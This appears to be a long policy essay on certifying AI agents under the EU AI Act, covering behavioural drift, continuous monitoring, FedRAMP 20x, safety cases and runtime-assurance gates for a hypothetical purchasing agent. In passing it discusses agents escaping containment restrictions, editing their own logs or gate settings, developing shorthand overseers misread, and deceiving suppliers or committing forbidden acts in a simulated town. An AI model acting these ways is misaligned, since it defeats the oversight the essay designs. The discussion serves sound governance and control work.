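Suppose the recruiting agent shortlisted 30% of applicants over 50 when it was assessed. In a later month, 100 applicants are over 50 and it shortlists 24 of them. Even without drift, chance would produce a figure that low in about one month out of nine. If the rate is still 24% after 2,500 applications from people over 50, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. So a large employer can discover that something has changed without having recorded the agent's state.

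It can't tell this way whether the agent changed or the applicants did. This year's older applicants may have less retail experience, for example. To find out, someone has to run the original agent on the new applications, which requires a saved copy of the agent, including its notes. A small employer with 100 applicants a year may not even notice a difference to investigate.

The objection therefore holds for agents whose state nobody records, but it doesn't show that drift is unmeasurable in principle. Nannini and colleagues themselves describe the gap as an engineering problem, and recommend taking regular snapshots of the agent's state and setting thresholds for drift.

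### When an updated agent is still the same agent

A rule that compared an agent at two times wouldn't need an event at all. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes one, based on a philosophical account of what makes an artefact the same thing over time. It describes an AI system by three properties:

- its function, *F*, which is what its designers made it to do
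- its trustworthiness profile, *P*, the set of requirements it must meet to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its trustworthiness level, *L*, a single measure of how well it meets them at a given time.

A system remains the same from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂ if

*F*(*t*₁) = *F*(*t*₂), *P*(*t*₁) = *P*(*t*₂) and *L*(*t*₁) = *L*(*t*₂).

Ferrario's example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more elderly patients. The provider retrains the model each night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's test the clinicians are right, because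 the new constraints and explanations altered the profile, even though the system still does the same job. They would be wrong if the provider had specified these changes in advance and the trustworthiness level had held up.

The drifting recruiting agent fails the test in a different way. Nobody updated it, and its function and profile have not changed, but it now treats some applicants worse. Its level has therefore fallen, which makes it a different system.

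Applied literally, the test is too strict, because any small dip in performance would make the agent count as a new system. An examiner would have to allow some tolerance, and should always measure it from the original baseline. Suppose the tolerance is two points and the agent's score falls by one point a month. The agent would fail in the third month when compared with its first assessment, but it would pass indefinitely if each score were compared only with the previous month's.

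Combining everything into one level could also hide a loss in fairness behind a gain in accuracy, so checking the main requirements separately would be safer. Ferrario offers the test as a way to make such judgements explicit and open to dispute, and does not claim to have validated it as a compliance procedure.

The same question arises for copies. If a provider sells the recruiting agent to twelve retailers, each copy will write its own notes. By the summer, the twelve copies may share a version number but rank the same candidate differently. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding whether two systems are the same at a given time, and largely leaves the matter to other legislation. A certificate that named only the version would cover all twelve copies, including any that had drifted badly.

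Even a permitted change can cause trouble for users. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that people who work with a system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. A clinician may see the same patient data produce a different recommendation and be unable to say why. Announcing every update would overwhelm users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only changes above a set threshold. A certificate could require these notices without requiring a new assessment each time.

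### Whether drifting agents can comply

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can't detect when its agent has left the assessed range of behaviour can't show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring are still adequate.

The strength of the conclusion depends on what "untraceable" means. If it means that the provider cannot notice a relevant change, the conclusion is close to true by definition. How many real agents it rules out is a separate, empirical question. The paper's best evidence concerns groups of agents. It cites a study by Rath that measured drift in such groups and found irregular patterns that current monitoring isn't designed to detect. It also says that no validated tools have yet been published for showing that drifting multi-agent systems conform.

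The conclusion is less convincing for a single recruiting agent. Its provider could keep copies of the notes and compare the agent's decisions with the baseline. The provider could also delete the notes every night, which would remove this source of drift but make the agent less useful.

The conclusion may also set a stricter standard than the Act does. Article 14 requires appropriate and proportionate oversight, and a duty to monitor is not obviously a duty to catch every deviation. A regulator might accept a sensible monitoring plan that occasionally missed something. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the Commission's own guidelines are not binding.

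Part of the argument is now out of date. Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion "the current legal position" in April 2026, when the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. A recruiting agent therefore cannot yet be in breach of the high-risk requirements, however much it drifts.

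A provider that has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a system by the deadline gets a further concession. It may keep supplying the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. But an agent's notes can transform its behaviour without changing its design. Read literally, the rule would still exempt a recruiting agent launched in November 2027, even if by 2029 it was rejecting people for reasons that nobody at the company had considered.

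### Replies from the Act's defenders

The Commission has so far fitted agents into the Act's existing categories. According to another law firm's summary, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines extend a principle for classifying high-risk systems to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system also describes agents well, since it mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents meet this definition.

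Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Its robustness provisions, for example, concentrate on technical redundancy, neglecting goals that shift gradually and failures that appear only after long use. The paper's argument doesn't help to measure this drift, however.

General-purpose agents may also never have had a first assessment. A company might give all its staff an assistant, which then starts comparing job candidates as part of a larger task. Schnurr notes that there is no assessed baseline to compare the assistant with, and that the rule depends on a deliberate decision to use it for recruitment, which nobody made.

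Schnurr also replies, more practically, that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. The recruiting agent's provider could assess it for all retail jobs, with several underlying models and a stated range of things it may remember. Later changes within those bounds would then count as foreseen.

This is a good solution if the provider tests the whole range. But an assessment that allows any combination of ten optional tools covers 1,024 combinations, and nobody will test them all. A provider could set broad limits, test a few typical cases and describe almost any later change as planned. A broad assessment of one system also would not cover the effects of a permitted update on other systems that use its output, as in Schnurr's example of four linked hospital systems.

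Schnurr wants to exempt routine updates from the rule, because providers might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies with an obvious interest in a lenient rule. The worry is still reasonable, because a provider that finds a flaw shouldn't have a reason to delay fixing it.

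To prevent abuse, Schnurr suggests that the authorities consider periodically checking whether many small updates, none substantial alone, have added up to a substantial modification. If the check covered drift as well as updates, it would also detect the agent that loses one point a month. But a periodic check is reassessment on a schedule, which suggests that a rule based on change also needs some fixed dates.

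### The unfinished standards

A provider that wants to know how broad an assessment may be, or how much drift is too much, would normally turn to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

Those standards are late. In early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the quality management standard had completed its public consultation. The standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity were still working drafts. The standards bodies were aiming to finish them in the last quarter of 2026, and Gardhouse and Oueslati reported in May that they were not yet final. Legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements.

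ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, can't fill the gap because following it gives no presumption of compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues add that it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the European standard must cover risks to people outside the organisation.

The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of recruiting agents will have three months to put the monitoring guidance into practice if they wait for it.

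## The case for continuous monitoring, and what it requires

Continuous monitoring could detect what happens between scheduled retests, as well as changes that should trigger a retest but go unnoticed. The operator measures the deployed system for as long as it runs, compares the results with the behaviour recorded at assessment (the baseline), and follows a plan agreed in advance when the two differ.

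The best argument for continuous monitoring is that most of the useful evidence appears after the examination. An examiner in March can test a group of agents only with the notes, customers and workload they have in March. If the agents then settle 500 insurance claims a day, by June the operator has records of about 45,000 real decisions, made with whatever the agents have stored since the examination. It would be strange to ignore those records and keep relying on a few thousand test cases. Records of real work also largely avoid the worry that a model behaves better when its inputs look like a test.

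Several organisations hold some version of this view. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends "maintaining authorization through production monitoring". Mirto and colleagues call for "post-deployment oversight and evidence refresh". The US government has gone further by putting the idea into practice, though for cloud computing rather than agents. Its Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. It described its older certification as "a point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies on automated checks that run every few days.

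### Supplementing, maintaining or replacing a certificate

People who favour monitoring may have any of three arrangements in mind.

- Monitoring can supplement a certificate. The certificate is valid until its expiry date, and monitoring is a separate duty. The EU's AI Act is similar, since a provider must collect performance data after release, but a bad month doesn't by itself undo the conformity assessment.
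- Monitoring can keep a certificate valid. The certificate lasts only while evidence keeps arriving and stays within agreed limits. If the operator switches off the logs, the certificate lapses, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the agents.
- Monitoring can replace a certificate. Buyers or regulators receive the live data and judge for themselves.

Replacing certification with continuous monitoring gives the most current picture, but many buyers couldn't use it. A small business can't interpret an agent's error rates, and no independent party has checked the figures. FedRAMP has not gone this far, as its 20x rules still include annual independent assessments (FedRAMP, 2026).

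The World Economic Forum recommends that a company write an authorisation record for each deployment, listing what the agents may do, who is accountable, what evidence supports the decision and when to authorise the system again. This is a company giving permission to its own agents, which is easy to mistake for certification. An outside certifier could use the same record, but would have to check it.

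Making a certificate's validity depend on monitoring requires the most supporting systems and procedures, because a faulty measurement could cause a company to lose its certificate or keep one it doesn't deserve.

### Recording what the examiner approved

Suppose an insurer uses three agents to settle small home-damage claims. An intake agent summarises each claim, an assessment agent decides how much the insurer owes, and a payment agent sends the money. All three keep notes. The World Economic Forum would authorise them as one system, even if the system's internal make-up later changes, and a certifier should probably do the same.

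The examiner needs a baseline for the whole system to judge whether, for example, a 70% approval rate in June is a problem. This could mean running the three agents together on 2,000 past claims and recording how many they approve, how much they pay and how many they pass to a person. Because results vary between runs, the examiner has to repeat some claims and record the spread as well as the average. The techniques are ordinary software testing and statistics. Choosing the claims is harder, because a baseline built on claims from a dry summer is a poor guide to how the system should perform during a month of floods.

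The insurer also needs versioned snapshots, which are dated copies of the agents' instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Engineers need them to tell whether the agents or the cases have changed, as with the recruiting agent, and to restore the earlier version.

Software teams have saved dated copies of code and settings for decades, and agents' notes are usually files or database entries. The model is harder to save. If another company hosts it, the insurer can record the version's name but can't keep a copy, and the host may withdraw that version. A certifier could require the host to keep certified versions available for a fixed period, though some hosts would presumably charge for this.

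### Recording what the agents do

A log should record every action and everything one agent passes to another. Suppose a claimant writes that the kitchen ceiling "has not collapsed yet" and the intake agent summarises this as "no structural damage". The assessment agent then offers £200 for repainting. The offer is reasonable given the summary, so a reviewer could find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the original claim, which a log of final decisions would not allow.

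Logging works well if software outside the agents writes the log. An agent that can edit its own log could erase a mistake while tidying up files. FedRAMP already expects cloud providers to keep central, tamper-resistant logs. Nannini and colleagues list a draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, among those that would support the AI Act. Complete logs would contain a second copy of customers' private details, so the insurer would need to restrict who can read them.

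Each running agent also needs its own identity. If all three agents share one account, the log can show that "claims-bot" paid someone £1,900, but not which agent sent the instruction, and the insurer can't cut off one agent without cutting off the others. Assigning identities gets harder when an agent starts temporary copies of itself to clear a backlog, because each copy needs an identity that expires when its work is done.

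Cloud systems can already issue separate credentials to programs, so this is feasible inside one company. It is harder when agents from different companies interact. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. A credential also identifies an agent without showing that it is unchanged since the examiner tested it. To show that, the operator would have to tie the credential to a snapshot of the agent and issue a new credential when the model, tools or instructions change.

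An agent's identity should be traceable to a responsible person. The World Economic Forum wants named owners for five decisions: setting the agent's role, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising events with serious consequences, and approving major changes. This arrangement depends little on technology. It usually fails because the named person changes jobs and nobody updates the record.

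### Deciding what counts as a problem

Logs are of little use unless someone analyzes them. The insurer could track the average payment, the shares of claims approved and passed to a person, the share of decisions reversed on appeal, and how often the assessment agent departs from the intake agent's summary. Comparing the agents matters because each could stay within its normal range while the relationship between them changes.

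Counting these things is easy, but judging whether a decision was right is harder. An approval rate can stay at 70% while the agents approve the wrong cases. A person can review a sample of decisions, or another model can review all of them, though it may make mistakes too. Judging decisions is the least mature part of monitoring, and the part a certificate of behaviour would depend on most.

Each measure needs a threshold that triggers a response. Otherwise, managers will decide what counts as serious after seeing the figures, when they have a reason to keep the system running. The statistics are well understood, but reducing false alarms means missing more real changes. Suppose the insurer checks 20 measures once a day, with thresholds that each would cross by chance one day in a hundred. If the measures vary independently, at least one will raise a false alarm on 18% of days, or about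 66 days a year. With thresholds that each would cross by chance only one day in a thousand, false alarms fall to about seven days a year.

### Stopping, reassessing and reporting

A person or a program must have the authority to stop the system. Otherwise, an alarm only notifies people of a problem. A program acts faster and doesn't need a manager's approval, but it will also act on false alarms. A sensible compromise is to let a program suspend payments at once and leave a person to decide whether to resume them.

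Revoking an agent's credentials already cuts off its access, but stopping a group of agents cleanly takes more design. If the payment agent stops halfway through a batch, some customers may be paid twice when it restarts. The insurer should therefore rehearse the stop in advance, with the examiner watching.

The operator then needs a rule for when to call the examiner back. A bug in a payment form may need only a repair, but a lasting change in which claims the agents approve should require at least a partial reassessment, even if EU law would not count it as a "substantial modification". Without such a rule, the operator could keep resetting the baseline as the agents drift. FedRAMP is a useful model for keeping reassessment affordable. If an applicant's first independent assessment is out of date, an assessor may review only what has changed since, unless the assessment is more than nine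 months old.

Finally, the certifier has to receive the results. Otherwise the insurer may know in June that its agents have drifted but keep the certificate on its website until March. Reports are simple to send automatically, and FedRAMP publishes standard data formats for this. But they are hard to trust because the company writing them could lose its certificate, so the certifier also needs access to the underlying logs and should sometimes choose its own sample.

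Most of these parts are available separately, at least inside one organisation. That leaves open whether the combined system can observe enough, and whether people can handle its alarms in time.

### Safety cases that live data can overturn

Measurements can support a claim that a system is safe only as part of an argument. A safety case sets out that argument in writing. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases, usually with evidence from analysis and tests done before operation. A safety case updated from live data also ties each claim to a measurement that could show that the claim is false.

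The insurer's overall claim might be that its agents settle small claims without causing unacceptable losses to customers. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Live measurement | Result that overturns the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent cannot pay more than £2,000 without a person's approval | Payments above £2,000, matched with approvals | One payment without an approval |
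| The agents wrongly reject fewer than 1% of the claims they reject | A person's review of 300 randomly chosen rejections each week | Enough mistakes that the reviews no longer support the 1% limit |
| The intake agent's summaries keep the facts that affect payment | Comparison of a sample of summaries with the original claims | Omissions above the rate found at assessment |
| The insurer can stop all payments within a minute | A monthly rehearsal | A rehearsal that takes longer |

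The sample must be large enough to support the claim. If reviewers check 300 random rejections and find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. If they find one mistake, they need to check about 475 rejections to make the same claim. An insurer that checks 50 a week and finds no mistakes can't make that claim from a single week's sample.

When a measurement overturns a claim, everything that depends on that claim loses support too. For example, if the summaries are unreliable, the assessment agent is working from worse information, so its baseline is much less informative. The safety case shows the certifier which parts to re-examine. It also makes the operator state in advance what would count as a bad result, which is harder to do honestly once the results are in.

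UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, takes this approach and calls the measurements safety performance indicators. The method is much less developed for AI agents. In Mirto and colleagues' survey, work on regulation relies mainly on regulatory analysis and assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Few papers of any kind in the survey deal with validity over time.

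A live safety case can also omit important claims, and better data can't fix that. For example, the three agents might develop a private shorthand that the insurer's staff misread. If nobody thought to claim that this won't happen, no measurement will test it, even if every line of the case is up to date. An independent examiner is useful here mainly for finding missing claims, which is a different skill from checking figures.

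### The precedent in federal cloud services

FedRAMP 20x is the closest existing model of a certificate that depends on continuing evidence. It sorts cloud services into classes, with stricter rules for higher classes. Providers must meet the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), which include logging modifications, checking configurations for drift, giving each user only the access they need, and disabling or securing privileged accounts after suspicious activity.

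The table gives the main intervals for two middle classes, from the certification rules and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026).

| Rule | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Check machines and software (required) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days |
| Check procedures and other non-machine resources (required) | Every 3 months | Every 3 months |
| Look for weaknesses in anything likely to drift (recommended) | Every month | Every 14 days |
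| Automated methods for each indicator | 1, recommended | 2, required |
| Reduce the most serious type of weakness (recommended) | Within 4 days | Within 2 days |

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the provider to send a report every three months to the agencies that use the service and to other necessary parties. The report covers changes made and planned, weaknesses the provider has decided to accept, and any reportable incidents. Agencies must review each report and consider whether the service's risk is still within the level they agreed to.

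FedRAMP also requires providers to treat a failure of their own monitoring as a vulnerability. Certifiers of agents should copy this rule, because otherwise a lack of alerts from a broken sensor could be mistaken for a lack of incidents. A rule from the pilot programme, since replaced, is also worth copying. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to examine the process that produces the evidence, and barred them from relying on screenshots or other static output except to judge that process.

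A provider that falls short may have to submit a corrective plan, appear publicly as "In Remediation" and eventually lose its certification. FedRAMP has shown that it will begin this process, at least over a simple requirement. In 2025 it found that urgent security messages were not reaching providers because many had neglected their inboxes, so it began testing every quarter whether providers would respond. In July 2026, the providers of 652 services responded, but the providers of 10 did not, even after repeated emails and appeals through their government customers. FedRAMP (2026) named all 10 services, including the one behind an autonomous security robot, and gave their providers two weeks to submit a plan or face revocation.

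The test checked whether anyone reads the mail, which is a poor measure of security. But mail does go unread in practice, and an agent certifier would need to run the same test on the people it lists as responsible.

The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether services certified this way suffer fewer breaches. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions in its second pilot and announced the first full Class C certification only in November (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March.

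The larger problem for agents is that FedRAMP's indicators mostly cover things a program can check, such as whether an account has access it doesn't need. The insurer's agents could satisfy every indicator while underpaying customers, because the file containing their mistaken notes would be properly encrypted, backed up and logged. The checks may also be too far apart, since an 88-hour run like OpenAI's could start and finish between two weekly checks.

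### The precedent in automated driving

Rules for automated vehicles come closer to monitoring behaviour. In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a type of vehicle until a national authority has approved it. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires the manufacturer to report events that occur after approval, such as collisions, driving outside the conditions the system was designed for, and failures to reach a safe stop when one was needed.

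The manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the European Commission. It has a month to report to them any other listed problems that it needs to remedy. It must also send a yearly report to the authority that granted the approval, showing, among other things, that performance on the road is consistent with the baseline assessed before sale. If a vehicle is found to be dangerous, the authorities can require a repair or recall, and can withdraw the approval.

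UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, has similar elements. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. Each car carries a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. These records resemble a log of handoffs between agents, except that the system hands over to a person.

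The most useful idea for agents is to combine urgent reports on individual events with periodic reports on overall performance. An insurer could report a £50,000 payment error the same day and cover gradual changes in approval rates in a monthly summary.

Agents lack two advantages that make the driving rules workable. First, a collision is hard to miss, but if an agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer may accept the decision. Second, cars of the same type and software should behave alike, so experience with one applies to the others. Copies of an agent can come to behave differently, so good results from one are weaker evidence about another.

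### What monitoring costs and who pays

Reliable cost figures are hard to find even for FedRAMP. In January 2026 it proposed making providers report what their assessments cost, but it dropped the idea a month later (FedRAMP, 2026). According to *FedRAMP Public Notices Explained*, a blog post from InfusionPoints, a company in the field, many commenters had objected that costs vary too much with a system's complexity and scope to be compared fairly.

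Assessments may become cheaper. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Assessment* lists 323 controls for the older scheme and 40 to 60 indicators for 20x, and reports that assessors expect costs to fall. This report comes from a consultancy, and the expected saving applies only to the assessment. The provider still has to build the automated checks and run them, about 120 rounds a year for a Class C service.

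Human reviewers are likely to account for much of the cost of monitoring agents. In the safety case above, reviewing 300 rejected claims a week at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. An insurer whose agents settle 500 claims a day can probably afford this. A small insurer with 30 rejections a week would have to review every one for ten weeks to gather the same evidence. Because small operators need the same sample size as large ones to support a safety claim, monitoring costs them more per decision, and a strict scheme could favour large operators.

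Groups of agents produce more text to monitor. Reading 1% of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, at a minute each, would take a person 450 hours. An operator can have a model read them instead, but then pays to run that model every time the agents write something.

The operator would pay most of these costs at first and recover what it could through prices. The vendor of the agents would pay for snapshots and logging tools, and the certifier would include the cost of reading reports in its fee. Customers who rely on the certificate also have to review reports. A federal agency that uses 50 certified cloud services has about 200 to review each year, and FedRAMP asks providers to stagger them so that agencies aren't overwhelmed.

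If monitoring is voluntary, operators will probably do less of it than customers would want, because they pay for all of it while much of the benefit goes to others, such as the claimant with the sagging ceiling. A certificate that lapses when monitoring stops would give operators a reason to keep paying, as long as losing the certificate costs them more than the monitoring does.

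## The case for certifying limits instead of behaviour

Retesting, reassessment and monitoring are all ways to keep a description of an agent's behaviour up to date. Supporters of the fourth view want an examiner to certify only what software outside the agent prevents it from doing instead. If that software caps an agent's spending at £10,000 a week, the cap still holds after a model update or after the agent has kept bad notes for six months.

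### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can tell an agent in its prompt never to place an order above £2,000. The model will usually comply, but only because of its training. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) call this a "soft constraint" and expect it to fail sometimes when an agent runs for a long time, drifts or reads hostile text. They cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that a hostile prompt of limited length can bring out any behaviour the underlying model has some chance of producing. Good test results therefore can't guarantee that a model will always follow an instruction, although the proof doesn't establish how often such failures happen in practice.

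An enforced limit uses a program, often called a gate, that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent asks to use a tool, the gate checks a set of conditions and blocks the request if any of them fails, regardless of the agent's reasons.

Akkil and colleagues built a simulated town with both kinds of rule, where ten agents live for 15 days. The platform blocks any attempt to vote outside the town hall. The rules against theft, violence and arson, however, are only text that the agents read, and the tools for all three work. Forbidden acts made up 5.3% of all actions when every agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but there were none when every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so instructions are sometimes enough. A gate on the arson tool would have prevented arson in both towns without anyone needing to know which model the agents ran on.

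More sophisticated gates can enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Agent-C. It achieved perfect compliance with its rules in retail and airline tests, although someone still has to write the right rules.

### A purchasing agent with five limits

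Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to buy linen, soap and cleaning products. The agent can start temporary sub-agents to compare products or ask for quotes. The group sets five limits.

- **Spending:** no order above £2,000, and no more than £10,000 in any seven days, counting all the agents' orders together.
- **Suppliers:** only the 40 on an approved list, with delivery only to the group's hotels.
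- **Time:** each agent's access expires after seven days unless a named manager renews it.
- **Sub-agents:** at most five at once, and they cannot start sub-agents of their own.
- **Shutdown:** one command removes every agent's access within a minute.

To order 60 towels, an agent sends the gate the supplier, price and delivery address. The gate checks these, along with the agent's access and the total already committed. If everything passes, the gate places the order using payment details that the agent never sees. Hiding those details is essential, because an agent with the card number could order straight from a supplier's website.

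Small mistakes in the design can make a limit much weaker than it looks. If the main agent and its five sub-agents each had a separate £10,000 allowance, the real cap would be £60,000. A cap per calendar week would allow £10,000 of spending on Sunday and another £10,000 on Monday. If two sub-agents each request £1,500 at the same time when only £2,000 is left, the gate could approve both unless it reserves the money as it checks.

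The gate must also check every order against the current limits. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with permission to spend $20,000. Partway through, its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

The same framework lists a shutdown method in which the main agent signals its sub-agents to stop, since they may otherwise keep running after it has shut down. Having the gate cut them all off directly would be safer, because the main agent may be the one that has gone wrong.

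A truthful certificate for this system could read:

> The examiner tested version 4.2 of the purchasing gate with its current settings. While that version and those settings are in use, and only the gate can make payments:
>
> - The agents cannot order from a supplier outside the approved list, or have goods delivered anywhere except the group's hotels.
> - They cannot commit more than £2,000 in one order, or more than £10,000 between them in any seven days.
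> - No more than five sub-agents can have access at once, and no agent can keep access beyond seven days unless a named manager renews it.
> - A shutdown command ends all the agents' access within one minute. It does not cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted.
>
> The examiner did not assess whether the agents' purchases are necessary or good value, or whether their messages are honest.

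An examiner could check these claims by reading the gate's code and trying to get past it. Reid and colleagues call the second part containment testing, in which testers take the model's place and try to break out of its restrictions. The hotel group could then change the model without making the certificate false, unless the new model found a hole that the testers missed. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's sandbox tests showed that this is a real possibility. Examiners would therefore need to repeat the containment test as models improve, but they wouldn't have to measure the agent's behaviour again.

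The certificate also permits a lot of waste. The agents could spend £10,000 a week, or about £520,000 a year, on soap that nobody needs without breaking a limit.

### The precedent in aviation

Engineers have used a similar idea, called runtime assurance, in aircraft for years. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then took control, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

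The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began that manoeuvre. When the path comes too close to the terrain, the system takes over, regardless of why the pilot is diving.

The general design is called the Simplex architecture. A decision module switches between a complex controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers have verified. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a related arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

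The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still rescue the system. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car is at distance *d* and can brake at a maximum rate *a*, it can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

*v* ≤ √(2*ad*).

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The purchasing agent could create a similar problem by signing a one-year contract for £2,000 of linen a week. The first week's order would pass the gate, and the group would then owe money for the other 51 weeks. So the gate has to count everything an order commits the group to, including later payments.

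Runtime assurance appeals to certifiers because the safety check doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. But the method relies on conditions that agents only partly meet.

| Condition | Aircraft | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through the check | Yes | Yes, if only the gate can pay |
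| Software can measure the danger | Yes, from height, speed and terrain | For spending and suppliers, but not for honesty |
| Software can predict what an action leads to | Yes, from the laws of motion | Only for simple effects, such as the remaining budget |
| A simple, verified program can take over | Yes | Sometimes, for example by repeating last month's order |
| There is a known safe state to return to | Yes, such as circling at a safe height | Sometimes, and it depends on the task |

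The lack of a known safe state is the most serious gap. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, but software agents have no general equivalent. Refusing an order for towels is harmless for a day or two, but stopping other kinds of agent can do damage. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has trialled agents that respond to network outages by moving critical applications to working hardware, and stopping one halfway might prolong the outage.

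Bensalem and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions shrink, or a person take over, when conditions fall outside those an assessor approved. If necessary, the system would enter a "minimal risk condition". For a delivery robot, this might mean standing still. For an agent partway through a company's payroll, someone would have to work out a safe stopping point in advance, and nobody can do that for an agent that might be doing almost anything.

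Some specialised agents have a good fallback. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex design to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. The trusted layer consists of validated algorithms, including one that detects and avoids other aircraft. An agent that negotiates with a linen supplier has no validated algorithm to fall back on.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) raises another difficulty: agents fail through faulty reasoning instead of broken hardware or explicit logic errors. This matters little for a spending cap, because an order is over budget whatever caused it, but it matters more if the decision module is supposed to detect faulty reasoning before the agent reaches a limit.

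The gate can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly. An agent that could edit the gate's settings could raise its own cap. People may also weaken the limits. One pilot told researchers that a single false rescue would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16 system. Hotel staff who keep seeing sensible orders refused will ask for a higher cap. The certificate should therefore state who may change the limits.

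Aviation engineers still test the complex controller when they use runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues state that runtime assurance should add to confidence in that controller, not replace it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing supplies some of the thresholds that the runtime check uses. The precedent therefore supports certifying limits as well as behaviour, rather than limits alone.

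### Harm through permitted messages

The purchasing agent has to write to suppliers, and it could invent a rival's lower offer to get a discount. The gate would allow the message because the supplier is approved. In Akkil and colleagues' simulation, the town with no theft, violence or arson had the most confirmed deception, carried out through ordinary messages.

The hotel group could restrict messages to a form with fields for product, quantity, price and date. This would prevent most lies, but also most negotiation. Leaks of private data have a better solution. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders, while separate software inserts the real values only for authorised recipients, so an agent can't reveal a guest's home address because it never sees it.

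A second model could instead check each message for lies, but it would miss some. Certifying that this filter catches 95% of false statements would still mean predicting behaviour, in this case the filter's. The examiner would have to ask whether the figure would still hold next month, which is the problem certifying limits was meant to avoid.

Bensalem and colleagues accept that some guarantees have to be probabilities. They also argue that no single check is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A gate can compare a plan with company policy before any work begins, for example, but can check whether a room is safe for a robot only once sensors have observed it. If three checks succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three succeed is at least

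*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2,

even if their failures are related. With three checks at 99%, this comes to 97%. An agent that takes 100 actions a week could then have up to three failures a week on average, which may be acceptable for soap but not for medicines. Estimating the three probabilities is also difficult, because an agent's successive actions aren't independent samples. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with extending the method to groups of agents.

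### Harm from many permitted actions

Some harm comes from many actions that are each reasonable. A shared limit often prevents this harm if one organisation controls all the agents and can count the relevant quantity. For example, the seven-day cap stops the agents from splitting a £20,000 purchase into ten orders of £2,000.

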